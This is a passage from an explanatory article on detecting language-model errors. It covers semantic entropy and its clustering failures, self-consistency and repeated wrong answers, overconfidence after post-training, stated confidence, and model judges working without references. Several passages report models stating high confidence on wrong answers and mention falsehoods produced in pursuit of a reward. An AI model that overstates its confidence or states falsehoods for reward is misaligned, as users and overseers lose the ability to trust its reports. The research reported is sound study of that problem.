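They also measured how accurate the remaining claims were after discarding the most suspect ones. Semantic entropy gave higher accuracy until they had discarded 20% of the claims, after which the second alternative was slightly better. This weakness matters on this data because 30% of the claims were false, so an editor would have to discard at least that many to remove them all.

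This is a small test. With 45 false and 105 true claims, an AUROC near 0.8 would have a standard error of about four points even if the claims were independent, and claims about the same person probably aren't. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, with 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 in total, plus the calls to split the text and write the questions. Farquhar and colleagues report that question writing was the main source of errors, because some questions missed the point of the claim.

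### When the clustering is wrong

In the *Nature* study, LLaMA 2 Chat 70B was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some of its answers gave the date as 1 October 1998, and others gave only the year. The exact date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the exact date, so the evaluator put them in separate clusters. Semantic entropy then flagged the question as a likely confabulation, although the answers were compatible and the reference answer gave only the year. Entropy over wordings classified the question correctly.

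The evaluator can also wrongly merge answers that differ. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, the question was which part of the body encephalitis inflames, and the evaluator treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer, although only the first is correct in this context. This kind of mistake lowers the score, whereas splitting answers that agree raises it.

The entailment model is therefore itself an evaluator, and its errors directly affect the score. If it splits ten equivalent answers into groups of seven and three, the entropy rises from 0 to 0.61. If it merges Hull and York in the 7–2–1 example, the entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.33. Either change could easily move an answer across a threshold.

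Kuhn and colleagues checked DeBERTa's judgements by hand on 300 generated answers and found them 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5% accurate on CoQA. This accuracy is high for a single judgement, but each question requires many. If errors were independent and equally common for all pairs, an evaluator with 92.7% accuracy would have only about a 51% chance of getting nine comparisons all right. Real errors are probably less evenly spread, so this is only a rough estimate.

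More recent evidence suggests that NLI classifiers have particular trouble when answers differ in length. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) collected 1,000 pairs of correct answers to the same question in which one was much longer than the other, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." The classifier gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.29, where 1 would mean full agreement.

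General-purpose programs that measure sentence similarity had the reverse problem: they rated contradictory answers as similar. When Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in each correct answer, the two versions still had an average similarity of 0.91.

The order of the answers can also matter, because the program compares each new answer only with the first member of each cluster. For example, under the relaxed rule from the biography test, the answers "1998", "1 October 1998" and "5 March 1998" can form either one cluster or two. If "1998" comes first, both dates match it, so all three answers end up in one cluster and the entropy is 0, which indicates complete agreement. If "1 October 1998" comes first, the March date contradicts it and starts a second cluster, which raises the entropy to 0.64.

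### Refinements since 2024

Several groups have tried to fix these problems, mostly by changing either the entropy calculation or the way answers are compared.

Ten samples may miss some of the meanings the model would produce, which makes discrete semantic entropy too low. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this with a method ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. Meanings that appear only once suggest that others remain unseen. In the 7–2–1 example, one answer in ten has a meaning that appears only once, so the method estimates a 10% chance that the next answer will have a new meaning. The basic ecological correction then raises the entropy from 0.80 to about 1.00. The paper's version also accounts for how similar the answers are.

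They compared estimates from ten samples with semantic entropy computed from 100 samples and token probabilities. The correction reduced the mean squared error for all 20 combinations of model and question set. For Llama 3.1 8B on biomedical questions, the error fell from 1.68 to 0.80. A more accurate entropy estimate doesn't necessarily detect wrong answers better, though. In their tests, an estimate of the number of meanings, including those absent from the samples, detected them better than any of the entropy estimates.

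Other refinements replace the clusters with degrees of similarity. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) observed in *Beyond Semantic Entropy* that newer models tend to give longer answers, which produce more clusters. Once every answer has its own cluster, discrete semantic entropy reaches its maximum, even if the answers nearly agree. Their score compares every pair of answers and gives the most weight to each answer's closest matches. On the five question sets from the *Nature* study, it raised the mean AUROC from 0.79 to 0.83 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.80 to 0.84 for Phi-3-mini.

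The similarity measure behind these gains is ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share, so the score again depends on wording. It may work because the model was prompted to answer as briefly as possible, so most of the words stated the fact in question. The correctness labels also came from word overlap with the reference, so a wordy answer could both lower the measured agreement and count as wrong, which might explain part of the gain.

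Li and Du (2026) let an answer belong partly to several clusters in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*. Their method had a higher average AUROC over four question sets than semantic entropy, at 0.828 versus 0.807 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.809 versus 0.801 for the smaller Llama 3.2 1B. Partial membership itself seems to help a little, since the smaller model's average dropped to 0.794 when Li and Du forced each answer into a single cluster and kept the rest of their method the same.

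Their results also suggest that five samples may be too few. With the smaller model, the AUROC was 0.729 with three samples, 0.775 with five, and 0.809 with both ten and fifty. They tested their own score, so the original semantic entropy may need fewer samples.

Hoche and colleagues kept the entropy formula but replaced the evaluator that compares answers. They collected responses from Llama 3.1 8B to questions with known answers and had another language model mark each response right or wrong. They then trained a small program to place two right answers to the same question close together and a right and a wrong answer far apart. Once trained, the program can compare answers to new questions without reference answers.

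This evaluator raised semantic entropy's mean AUROC from 0.610 to 0.726 over 18 combinations of models and question sets, half of them with questions about images. Hoche and colleagues also tried it in other scores that compare sampled answers, and it improved results in 120 of 126 comparisons in all. It also compared answers faster, taking 0.03 seconds per question instead of 1.18.

The gain of nearly 12 points is much larger than those from changing the calculation, but the starting point was unusually low. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy with the NLI classifier scored only 0.577 in this study, and the new evaluator raised it to 0.840. Li and Du got between 0.82 and 0.86 for ordinary semantic entropy on TriviaQA with other models, so the new evaluator may have mainly fixed a failure that didn't occur to the same extent elsewhere. The low score still shows how much a poor evaluator can weaken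 semantic entropy, and why it's worth reading some of the clusters before trusting the scores.

### Errors that don't vary

Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to confabulations, the wrong answers that change from one sample to the next. They exclude errors a model learned from false training data, falsehoods it produces in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. In their blog post, they say a low score can rule out a careless error with moderate confidence, and they warn against relying on it for more than that.

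The AUROC of 0.790 counts all wrong answers, including these systematic ones, so Farquhar and colleagues regard it as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. They also infer that confabulations make up a large part of all errors, because the trained classifier did worse than the method even though it could in principle detect other kinds of error too. This inference is fairly weak. The classifier was simple and trained on only 400 questions from each set, which may be why it did worse. How often models repeat a wrong answer has to be measured directly.

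The later refinements have the same limit. If all ten answers give the same false birthplace, no meaning appears only once, so the ecological correction adds nothing. Scores based on degrees of similarity show close agreement, and Hoche and colleagues' evaluator correctly groups the identical false answers together.

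## When is agreement between samples evidence of truth?

Agreement between samples is evidence that an answer is right only if samples agree more often on right answers than on wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and its samples agree on 90% of the right answers (720) and 20% of the wrong ones (40). Of the 760 answers on which the samples agree, 720 are right, so agreement raises the chance that an answer is right from 80% to 95%. If the samples agree on 70% of the wrong answers (140) instead, 720 of 860 are right, and agreement raises the chance only to 84%.

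The general formula is Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence:

P(right, given agreement) = a × r / [a × r + (1 − a) × w]

Here a is the share of answers that are right, r is the share of right answers on which the samples agree, and w is the share of wrong answers on which they agree. With a at 80% and r at 90%, different values of w give these results:

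| Wrong answers on which samples agree (w) | Chance of being right if samples agree | Chance of being right if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99% | 29% |
| 20% | 95% | 33% |
| 50% | 88% | 44% |
| 70% | 84% | 57% |
| 90% | 80% | 80% |

If samples agree on 90% of right answers (r) and 90% of wrong ones (w), their agreement is no evidence that an answer is right. A higher r can't make up for a high w. If a model gets 80% of questions right and its samples agree on every right answer, a w of 70% still means that only 85% of the answers they agree on are right. For a model of given accuracy, that percentage depends mostly on w. It also depends on accuracy, and if the model gets only half the questions right, an r of 90% and a w of 70% bring it down to 56%.

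### What more samples measure

Drawing more samples measures the distribution of a model's answers more precisely. If ten samples all name York as the painter's birthplace, the model might still give other answers up to 26% of the time (at the usual 95% confidence level). After 100 identical answers, that limit drops to 3%, but the extra samples give no better evidence of where the painter was born.

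Adding samples can make a majority vote less accurate. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, Hull, 40% of the time and answers York the other 60%. A majority vote is right 32% of the time with 5 samples, 21% with 15 and 15% with 25.

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples per question from each of two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Voting over all 64 was less accurate than taking one sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B.

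Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on the remaining questions were larger than the losses. The number of harmed questions also overstates the damage. If only 5% of the samples for a question are right, voting lowers the expected accuracy from 5% to about 0, which counts the same as a drop of 40 points.

### How often models repeat a wrong answer

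Tan and colleagues counted errors in nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Errors that varied between samples became much less common as the models grew, but self-consistent errors, which recurred in all 15 samples, stayed about as common or became slightly more so.

If a model improves without making fewer self-consistent errors (wrong answers that its samples agree on), agreement adds less information, even though an agreed answer is more likely to be right. Suppose a small model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and makes 100 self-consistent errors. If its samples agree on 90% of the right answers and on none of the other mistakes, an agreed answer has an 84% chance of being right, 24 points above the model's overall accuracy. A larger model gets 800 right but makes the same 100 self-consistent errors. With the same agreement rates,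 its agreed answers are right 88% of the time, only 8 points above its overall accuracy.

Tan and colleagues also tested how well semantic entropy detects each kind of error. For Llama 3.1 8B on the SciQ science questions, the AUROC was 0.46 when all the wrong answers were self-consistent errors and 0.88 when they all varied between samples. Across four models and both question sets, the AUROC ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors and from 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied.

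Part of this failure follows from how the researchers selected the errors. An error counts as self-consistent only if 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all match the greedy answer. Semantic entropy then uses ten samples at the same temperature, which will nearly always match too, giving a score of about 0. No right answer can score below 0, and some score higher because their samples vary, so an error that scores 0 can at best tie with a right answer. If every self-consistent error and 92% of the right answers scored exactly 0, the AUROC would be 0.46, because a tie counts as half a success.

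The selection also inflates the AUROC of 0.88, because it removes the errors that semantic entropy is bound to miss. For a realistic mix of errors, the AUROC is the average of the two figures, weighted by how common each kind of error is. If a quarter of the errors were self-consistent, it would be 0.78, and if half were, it would be 0.67. The frequency of self-consistent errors therefore matters more than the AUROC on those errors alone.

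The selection is a weaker explanation for the results of methods that don't compare samples. On the same questions, asking Llama whether its answer was true detected self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.63 and other errors with an AUROC of 0.76. A probe trained on the model's internal states scored 0.79 and 0.92. Repeated errors therefore seem harder to detect from the model's other signals too, so Tan and colleagues propose adding the internal states of a second model.

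For stronger models, the evidence is mixed. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested four models from 2025 on an official 77-question US law school admission test and sampled five answers to each question. It reports that the few remaining errors were identical in all five answers, although voting corrected two of Claude Opus 4's errors.

Results were better on a larger set of 1,037 questions from the same exam. GPT-5's first answer was wrong on 28 of them, and a vote over five answers corrected 18 of these errors without introducing any new ones. The five answers differed on only about 75 questions, and someone who reviewed just those would have found at least 18 of the 28 errors.

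Other questions produce more repeated errors. Bahuguna describes a test by Zhang et al. (2026), who gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 financial questions in several different wordings. The models answered about 90% correctly, but 60% of their errors were at least 80% consistent across the wordings. If we assume that 95% of right answers were that consistent, consistency would raise the chance of being right only from 90% to 93%.

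### High agreement on hard questions

Agreement is a particularly weak signal on questions that a model often gets wrong. In Bahuguna's test, at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed on 59 questions, and the answer they agreed on was right for 52.5% of them. Llama's samples agreed that much on 35 questions, and their answer was right for 28.6%. That is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and slightly below the 30.4% for questions on which fewer than half of Llama's samples agreed. Llama was close to guessing overall, so Qwen's result is more informative.

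In a larger test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions. 53 people had collected the samples for a graduate computer science course, with 50 samples for each question they ran. In 77% of GPT-4.1's cases on GPQA, at least 80% of the samples agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

Ding's published rates are enough to work out r and w, counting samples as agreeing when at least 80% give the same answer:

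| Model and questions | Majority answer right | Agreement when right (r) | Agreement when wrong (w) | Right when samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 83% | 71% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, same questions | 52% | 76% | 47% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, second group of questions | 52% | 69% | 48% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with written reasoning, second group | 58% | 73% | 39% | 72% |

For GPT-4.1, agreement raised the chance of being right by only four percentage points, because the samples agreed almost as often on wrong answers as on right ones. The smaller model was about as accurate, but agreement between its samples was stronger evidence that an answer was right. So more frequent agreement between a model's samples doesn't necessarily make that agreement more reliable evidence.

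The data have weaknesses. The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions, and some GPQA questions may have wrong reference answers, which would make right answers look like repeated errors. Ding therefore reran 48 questions with known versions. GPT-4.1's average agreement was again higher than the smaller model's (89% compared with 82%), and both models got 48% right.

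He also tried three Claude models on 48 GPQA questions, with ten samples each. For Claude Opus 4.7, at least 80% of the samples gave the same answer to 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of such answers were wrong. With so few questions, the difference between the two models could be partly due to chance.

Some of the agreement on multiple-choice questions comes from the position of the options. If a model tends to choose C when it's unsure, its samples will agree on C regardless of which answer is listed there. Ding tested this by shuffling the options of 48 questions. The smaller GPT-4.1 model's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and it chose the same answer in every order for only 35% of the questions. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 46% to 39%, and it chose the same answer in every order for 56%. Both models chose D only about 15% of the time,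 even though shuffling put different answers there.

The fall in accuracy could be partly chance because the sample sizes are small, but the unstable answers are a problem in themselves. A simple precaution is to shuffle the options separately for each sample and compare the contents of the chosen options instead of their letters. A preference for one letter would then scatter the answers instead of making them agree.

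However, most agreement on a wrong answer seems to come from the model's stable preference for that answer. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026; not the team behind the financial test) compared separate runs of the same question, each with many samples. For each run, they used the other runs to estimate how often the model gave each wrong answer, then simulated independent samples with those frequencies. If the simulation produces as much agreement as the real run, the model's preference is enough to explain the agreement.

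For five open models, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement on wrong answers. For GPT-4.1, using Ding's data, it reproduced 81–93% of that agreement on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME, a high school mathematics competition with whole-number answers. Letting the preference vary from run to run more than accounted for the rest, and such variation is plausible because different people had written the prompts.

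This explains why drawing more samples doesn't help, but not why the model prefers the wrong answer. Agreement was still somewhat informative for GPT-4.1, with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.85, so the researchers describe it as graded evidence, not certification.

### When the share of agreeing samples matches the chance of being right

In some models, the share of samples that agree is close to the probability that the answer is right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled answers at temperature 1 from models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They grouped the answers by meaning and used the share of answers with the most common meaning as the model's confidence. Base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

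Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by how base models learn. Training penalizes a model for giving low probability to the text that actually comes next. Suppose a model gives 70% of its probability to one answer on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. It could reduce its average penalty by shifting some probability to other answers, and training tends to find such easy improvements. But the model can make this correction only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. The researchers prove one step of this argument and support the others with experiments and weaker proofs.

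A model calibrated in this way would rarely make self-consistent errors, because when it puts nearly all its probability on one answer, that answer is nearly always right. Frequent self-consistent errors are therefore a form of overconfidence.

The result also depends on temperature. At 0.5, the setting Tan and colleagues used, a model that assigns probabilities of 70% and 30% to two single-token answers would sample the first about 84% of the time, so it would look overconfident even if it were well calibrated.

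### How later training affects repeated errors

Most people use models that have been through post-training, in which developers teach a base model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers, breaks the calibration of base models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models and found that tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but raised calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1%.

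Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, followed confident errors through the stages of post-training. They counted an answer as confident if its token probabilities averaged at least 0.95 (as a geometric mean), and tested each version on 22,267 factual questions. One of their models was Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B for which the developers released a copy after each stage:

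| Version of the model | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After training on example answers | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After training on preferred answers | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Post-training made the model confident about more right answers and more wrong ones, but the number of confident wrong answers grew faster. Huang and colleagues attribute part of this to preference training, which rewards the model for widening the gap in probability between a preferred answer and a rejected one. The reward has no upper limit, so training keeps pushing the probabilities apart even when the model doesn't know the fact.

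The paper then tested whether confident errors would change if the models were asked again. Across ten more answers to each question at temperature 0.7, errors persisted 68.4% of the time. The paper describes this figure both as a share of the errors and as a share of the new answers, which aren't the same. At temperature 1, persistence fell to 44% for Mistral-7B and 50% for Qwen3-8B, but the right answer appeared only about one time in nine.

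Sampling was of little use for confident answers. Agreement between samples distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.54 for Mistral and 0.52 for Qwen. As with Tan and colleagues' test, this is partly due to how the answers were selected, since answers with such high token probabilities are likely to recur whether right or wrong.

Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on instruction-tuned ones. The 0.51 can't hold for instruction-tuned models in general, because Farquhar and colleagues measured an average of 0.79 on models that were all tuned for chat or instructions. It probably applies only to confident answers or to especially difficult questions.

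The size of the increase in confident errors is also uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. For Qwen3-8B, confident errors rise from 50 to 1,768 (about 35-fold) in one table and from 92 to 924 (about 10-fold) in another. The tables also differ on whether instruction tuning raised or lowered accuracy. All the tables show a large increase in confident errors, so the direction is more believable than any particular multiple.

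### How reasoning affects repeated errors

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. Comparing one with an ordinary model doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two usually differ in their training as well. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) avoided this by using Qwen3 models, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the model. Althoubi tested versions with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with eight samples per question.

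His measure, the collision index, is the chance that two wrong samples picked at random give the same wrong answer. If a question has n wrong samples, and n₁, n₂ and so on of them give each particular wrong answer, then

collision index = [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] / [n(n − 1)]

Suppose two of eight samples correctly name Hull as the painter's birthplace, four name York and two name Leeds. The six wrong samples give an index of (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5) = 14/30, or 0.47. The index would be 1 if all six named York and 0 if they named six different towns.

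Switching reasoning on raised the average index in all ten comparisons (two models on five question sets), by a median of 0.13. On GPQA, for example, the index rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for the smaller model and from 0.61 to 0.74 for the larger one. The 95% confidence intervals for four of the ten increases included zero, so the evidence is mainly that all ten changes were in the same direction.

Reasoning also changes which questions a model gets wrong, and the questions it still gets wrong may be ones where it tends to repeat the same wrong answer. Althoubi checked this by using only questions on which the model made at least two errors in both modes. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions. A preference for certain option letters is also unlikely to explain the rise, because the model and the prompt were the same in both modes.

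Reasoning also makes errors less common, which works in the opposite direction. Althoubi counted the questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right, where the pattern of wrong answers can decide a vote. On average, their share fell from 36.9% with reasoning off to 13.6% with it on. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, going from one sample to a vote over eight removed a quarter of the errors, both for reasoning models and for the others he tested. Giving more weight to samples that looked more confident didn't reliably improve the vote.

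Suppose reasoning raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 85%, and raises the share of wrong answers on which its samples agree from 40% to 60%. If the samples agree on 90% of right answers in both modes, an agreed answer is right 77% of the time without reasoning and 89% of the time with it. The agreed answer is more reliable with reasoning because the model is more accurate. Agreement raises the chance that an answer is right by 17 points without reasoning, but by only about 4 with it.

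In Althoubi's tests, agreement remained useful for ranking answers when reasoning was on, though less so than when it was off. Turning reasoning on lowered the AUROC of agreement from 0.95–0.96 to 0.92–0.94 on MATH-500, and from 0.87–0.89 to 0.81–0.83 on the other four question sets together.

Ding's results and the Qwen3 results could both be true, even though Ding found that written reasoning lowered the share of wrong majorities with high agreement from 48% to 39%. His measure also counts right samples, so if reasoning leads some samples to the right answer, agreement on the wrong one can fall below 80% even if the remaining wrong samples are more alike than before. Asking GPT-4.1 mini to write out its steps may also have a different effect from the reasoning trained into Qwen3.

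### When right answers disagree

Samples can also disagree when all of them are correct. If someone asks for an animal that lives in the desert, ten samples might name ten different desert animals. Discrete semantic entropy would then be at its maximum, just as it would be if the model had invented ten different birthplaces for the same person.

When many questions have several right answers, this affects the meaning of disagreement more than that of agreement. In the example with 80% accuracy and a w of 20%, suppose the samples agree on only half of the right answers for this reason. The chance that an agreed answer is right falls from 95% to 91%, while the chance that an answer with disagreement is right rises from 33% to 71%. Discarding every answer with disagreement would then remove mostly right ones.

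*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) measures the problem with 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single right answer. Another, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," accepts any of several answers. The third is the single-answer question with details removed until nobody could answer it without asking what it meant. People checked all the questions.

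They tested 16 ways of estimating uncertainty on five models. Their score measures how much the accuracy of the remaining answers improves as a system rejects the most uncertain ones, where 0 is no better than random rejection and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on questions with a single answer and 0.429 on those with several. All the other methods also scored lower on questions with several answers, including methods that don't compare samples. The score for asking the model to state its confidence in words fell from 0.611 to 0.262.

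It's less clear what counts as a false alarm when the question is ambiguous. "When did she move to Leeds?" has two correct answers if the painter moved there in 1931, left, and came back in 1946. If five samples give 1931 and five give 1946, the entropy is 0.69, even though the model may know both dates. The disagreement can wrongly suggest that the model lacks the facts, but it is still a useful sign that the model should ask which move the user means.

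Goloburda and colleagues take the second view. They count any direct answer to an ambiguous question as wrong and a request for clarification as right. When they mixed ambiguous questions with single-answer ones, semantic entropy scored 0.444, so it was often not high where it should have been. This can happen when the model interprets a question the same way every time. If all ten samples give 1931, there is no sign in them that the question had another meaning.

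The simplest way to avoid false alarms is to ask questions with only one answer, such as "In which year did she first move to Leeds?" Another way is to have the evaluator check whether two answers can both be true, instead of whether they mean the same thing. "Camel" and "scorpion" would no longer count as disagreement. But this makes some invented answers harder to catch. A painter can have had several teachers, so if each sample invents a different one, all the names could be true and the check would find nothing wrong.

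## Can a model judge an answer simply by being asked?

A person can show a model one answer and ask whether it is right, instead of comparing samples. The model can return a verdict, a confidence level or a grade, usually in a single short call. How reliable the response is depends largely on whether the model could have answered the question correctly itself.

### The probability of "True"

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used the true-or-false prompt as a self-check and called its score P(True). The model first answers a question. A second prompt then contains the question, the model's answer, and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability that the model gives to "(A)".

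The researchers tested this on base models with up to 52 billion parameters, using trivia, arithmetic, word problems and programming tasks. When the prompt contained only the question and answer, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding 20 examples of answers already marked true or false made it reasonably well calibrated. The examples improved the AUROC less, so the model could already rank its answers, and the problem was mostly the scale of its probabilities. But someone has to mark those 20 answers, so this version of P(True) isn't entirely free of references.

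Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models than at judging their own. This makes sense because a model's own wrong answers are ones to which it assigned a fair amount of probability. Showing a model five of its own samples before asking about one of them improved its judgments a lot for short answers and less for long ones such as programs.

Chat models also tend to be more confident in an answer when the chat format marks it as their own rather than the user's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested six open models on identical answers, placed either in the model's reply or in the user's message. When the answer appeared as the model's own reply, P(True) was 16 percentage points higher on average, confidence stated as a percentage was 18 points higher, and confidence chosen from a scale of words ("very low" to "very high") was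 27 points higher.

The paper's remedy is to paste the answer into the user's message before asking the model to judge it. This improved calibration, but in the test the models had to rate all four options of each multiple-choice question. Three of the four are wrong, so almost anything that lowers confidence would look like an improvement.

### Stated confidence and grades

With black-box access, the simplest approach is to ask the model for its answer and its confidence as a percentage. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence on 60 of them and gets 54 right, and it states 50% on the other 40 and gets 20 right. This model is perfectly calibrated, because its stated confidence matches its accuracy in both groups. A second model gives the same answers but states 99% on the first group and 90% on the second. Its average confidence is about 95%, but it is right only 74%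 of the time, so it is badly overconfident.

Both models have the same AUROC, 0.75, because they rank the answers identically. Anyone with enough marked answers could therefore correct the second model's confidence by reading its "99%" as 90% and its "90%" as 50%. This correction isn't possible when a model states nearly the same confidence for every answer.

Both kinds of overconfidence occur in practice. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) asked models questions about tables. GPT-4o stated an average confidence of 99.5% and was right 76.2% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stated 88.9% and was right 65.5% of the time. Both overstated their accuracy by about 23 points, but Gemini's confidence was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o, where 0.5 is chance.

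Newer models still differ a great deal in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited question-answering agents from six companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated, and mildly overconfident in the harder condition, where the evidence was buried. In that condition, GPT-5.6 Sol gave only 5 of its 123 answers a confidence below 90%, and four of those five were wrong. Low confidence was a useful warning, but the other 22 wrong answers had a confidence of 90% or more. Across all six companies, 72% of wrong answers had a confidence of 80% or more.

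Asking a model about rival answers too can reveal when its confidence in one answer means little. Suppose a model, asked separately about each town, is 80% confident that a painter was born in Hull, 70% confident about York and 60% about Leeds. Only one can be true, but the confidences add up to 210%. Dividing by that total lowers the confidence in Hull to 38%. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) had models produce ten rivals for each answer and found that total confidence was higher on questions they got wrong. The same was true of GPT-4.1 on difficult factual questions. High confidence in one answer may therefore mean only that the model gives high confidence to any plausible answer.

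Ratings have similar weaknesses. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judges, three of them trained for the task, rated single responses without a reference. Repeated ratings of the same response differed, and most ratings were near the top of the scale, which makes it hard to tell a good response from a mediocre one.

### Is checking easier than answering?

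The argument for asking a model to check its own answer is that checking can be easier than answering. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but it's quick to check that 83 times 97 is 8,051. If the same holds for language models, they should be able to catch errors that they couldn't avoid making.

Kadavath and colleagues found some support for this intuition. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. They concluded that as models get larger, their ability to evaluate answers improves faster than their ability to produce them.

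This evidence is weaker than it looks because the answers were sampled at temperature 1. A model that answers Hull 70% of the time and York 30% of the time can reject a sampled York simply because it gives Hull a higher probability, without using any information beyond what it used to answer. To show that checking is easier than answering, a test would have to find that the model rejects its own most probable answers when they are wrong.

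The objection to the argument is that checking a fact takes the same knowledge as stating it. The sentence "She was born in Hull" doesn't include anything that would help a model check the painter's birthplace if it lacks this information. The example of 83 and 97 is different because the question and the answer contain everything needed for the check.

Which side is right therefore depends on the task. Checking is usually easier when a known procedure can test the answer, as with factors, a program that comes with tests, or a text that must stay under 200 words. The objection mostly holds for isolated facts, although partial knowledge can still help. A model may recognize a teacher's name that it would not have produced, or know that the painter exhibited in 1905 and so could not have been born in 1908.

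For a third group of tasks, checking an answer means doing the work again. For example, confirming the median efficiency of several hundred solar cells requires recalculating it from the data. Many questions in finance, law and science combine these cases. A model can verify some steps from the text, but has to know a rule to check others.

### Grading questions that the judge can't answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges need to know the answer to a question to grade responses to it. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked solutions, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and experts marked the 1,200 responses. Five of the six models then served as judges, so the researchers knew which questions each judge had answered correctly.

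In the main test, a judge saw one right and one wrong response and had to pick the right one. These are the results for GPT-4o, given as its agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance):

| GPT-4o's own answer to the question | No reference | Its own answer as the reference | Expert's answer as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

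Without a reference, GPT-4o judged answers well only on questions it could answer itself. Writing its own answer first helped when that answer was right and hurt when it was wrong. Judges that marked one response at a time, which is closer to a self-check, also did better on questions they could answer. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, had a kappa of 0.61 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.13 on the others.

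GPT-4o reached 0.83 on the same questions when it was given an expert's answer, so the responses were not inherently hard to grade. Still, questions that a judge gets wrong are presumably harder in general, which could explain part of the drop. The 0.83 may also be slightly inflated, because the experts had the same reference when they marked the responses.

The result is especially bad for self-checks. A model's wrong answers are usually to questions it can't answer, so it is weakest at judging the answers it is supposed to catch. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output, can make this worse.

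A model can write the reference, as long as the reference is correct. On the questions that GPT-4o got right, the five judges had an average kappa of 0.69 with expert references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers after people had verified them. The average fell to 0.46 without a reference and to 0.21 with a subtly wrong one. Verification matters because a model's answers can be wrong. When Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the GPT-4 answers that the existing benchmark supplied as references, they found a wrong result or invalid reasoning in 15 of the 40.

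Stronger judges haven't removed the need for a reference. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) used 755 questions about solar cells, with answers computed from 45,441 device records. The open model Qwen3-14B wrote 4,530 answers under six setups, and 20.4% were right. Claude Opus 5.5's verdicts on these answers agreed almost perfectly with the computed truth when it had the reference (kappa 0.98), but much less without it (0.56).

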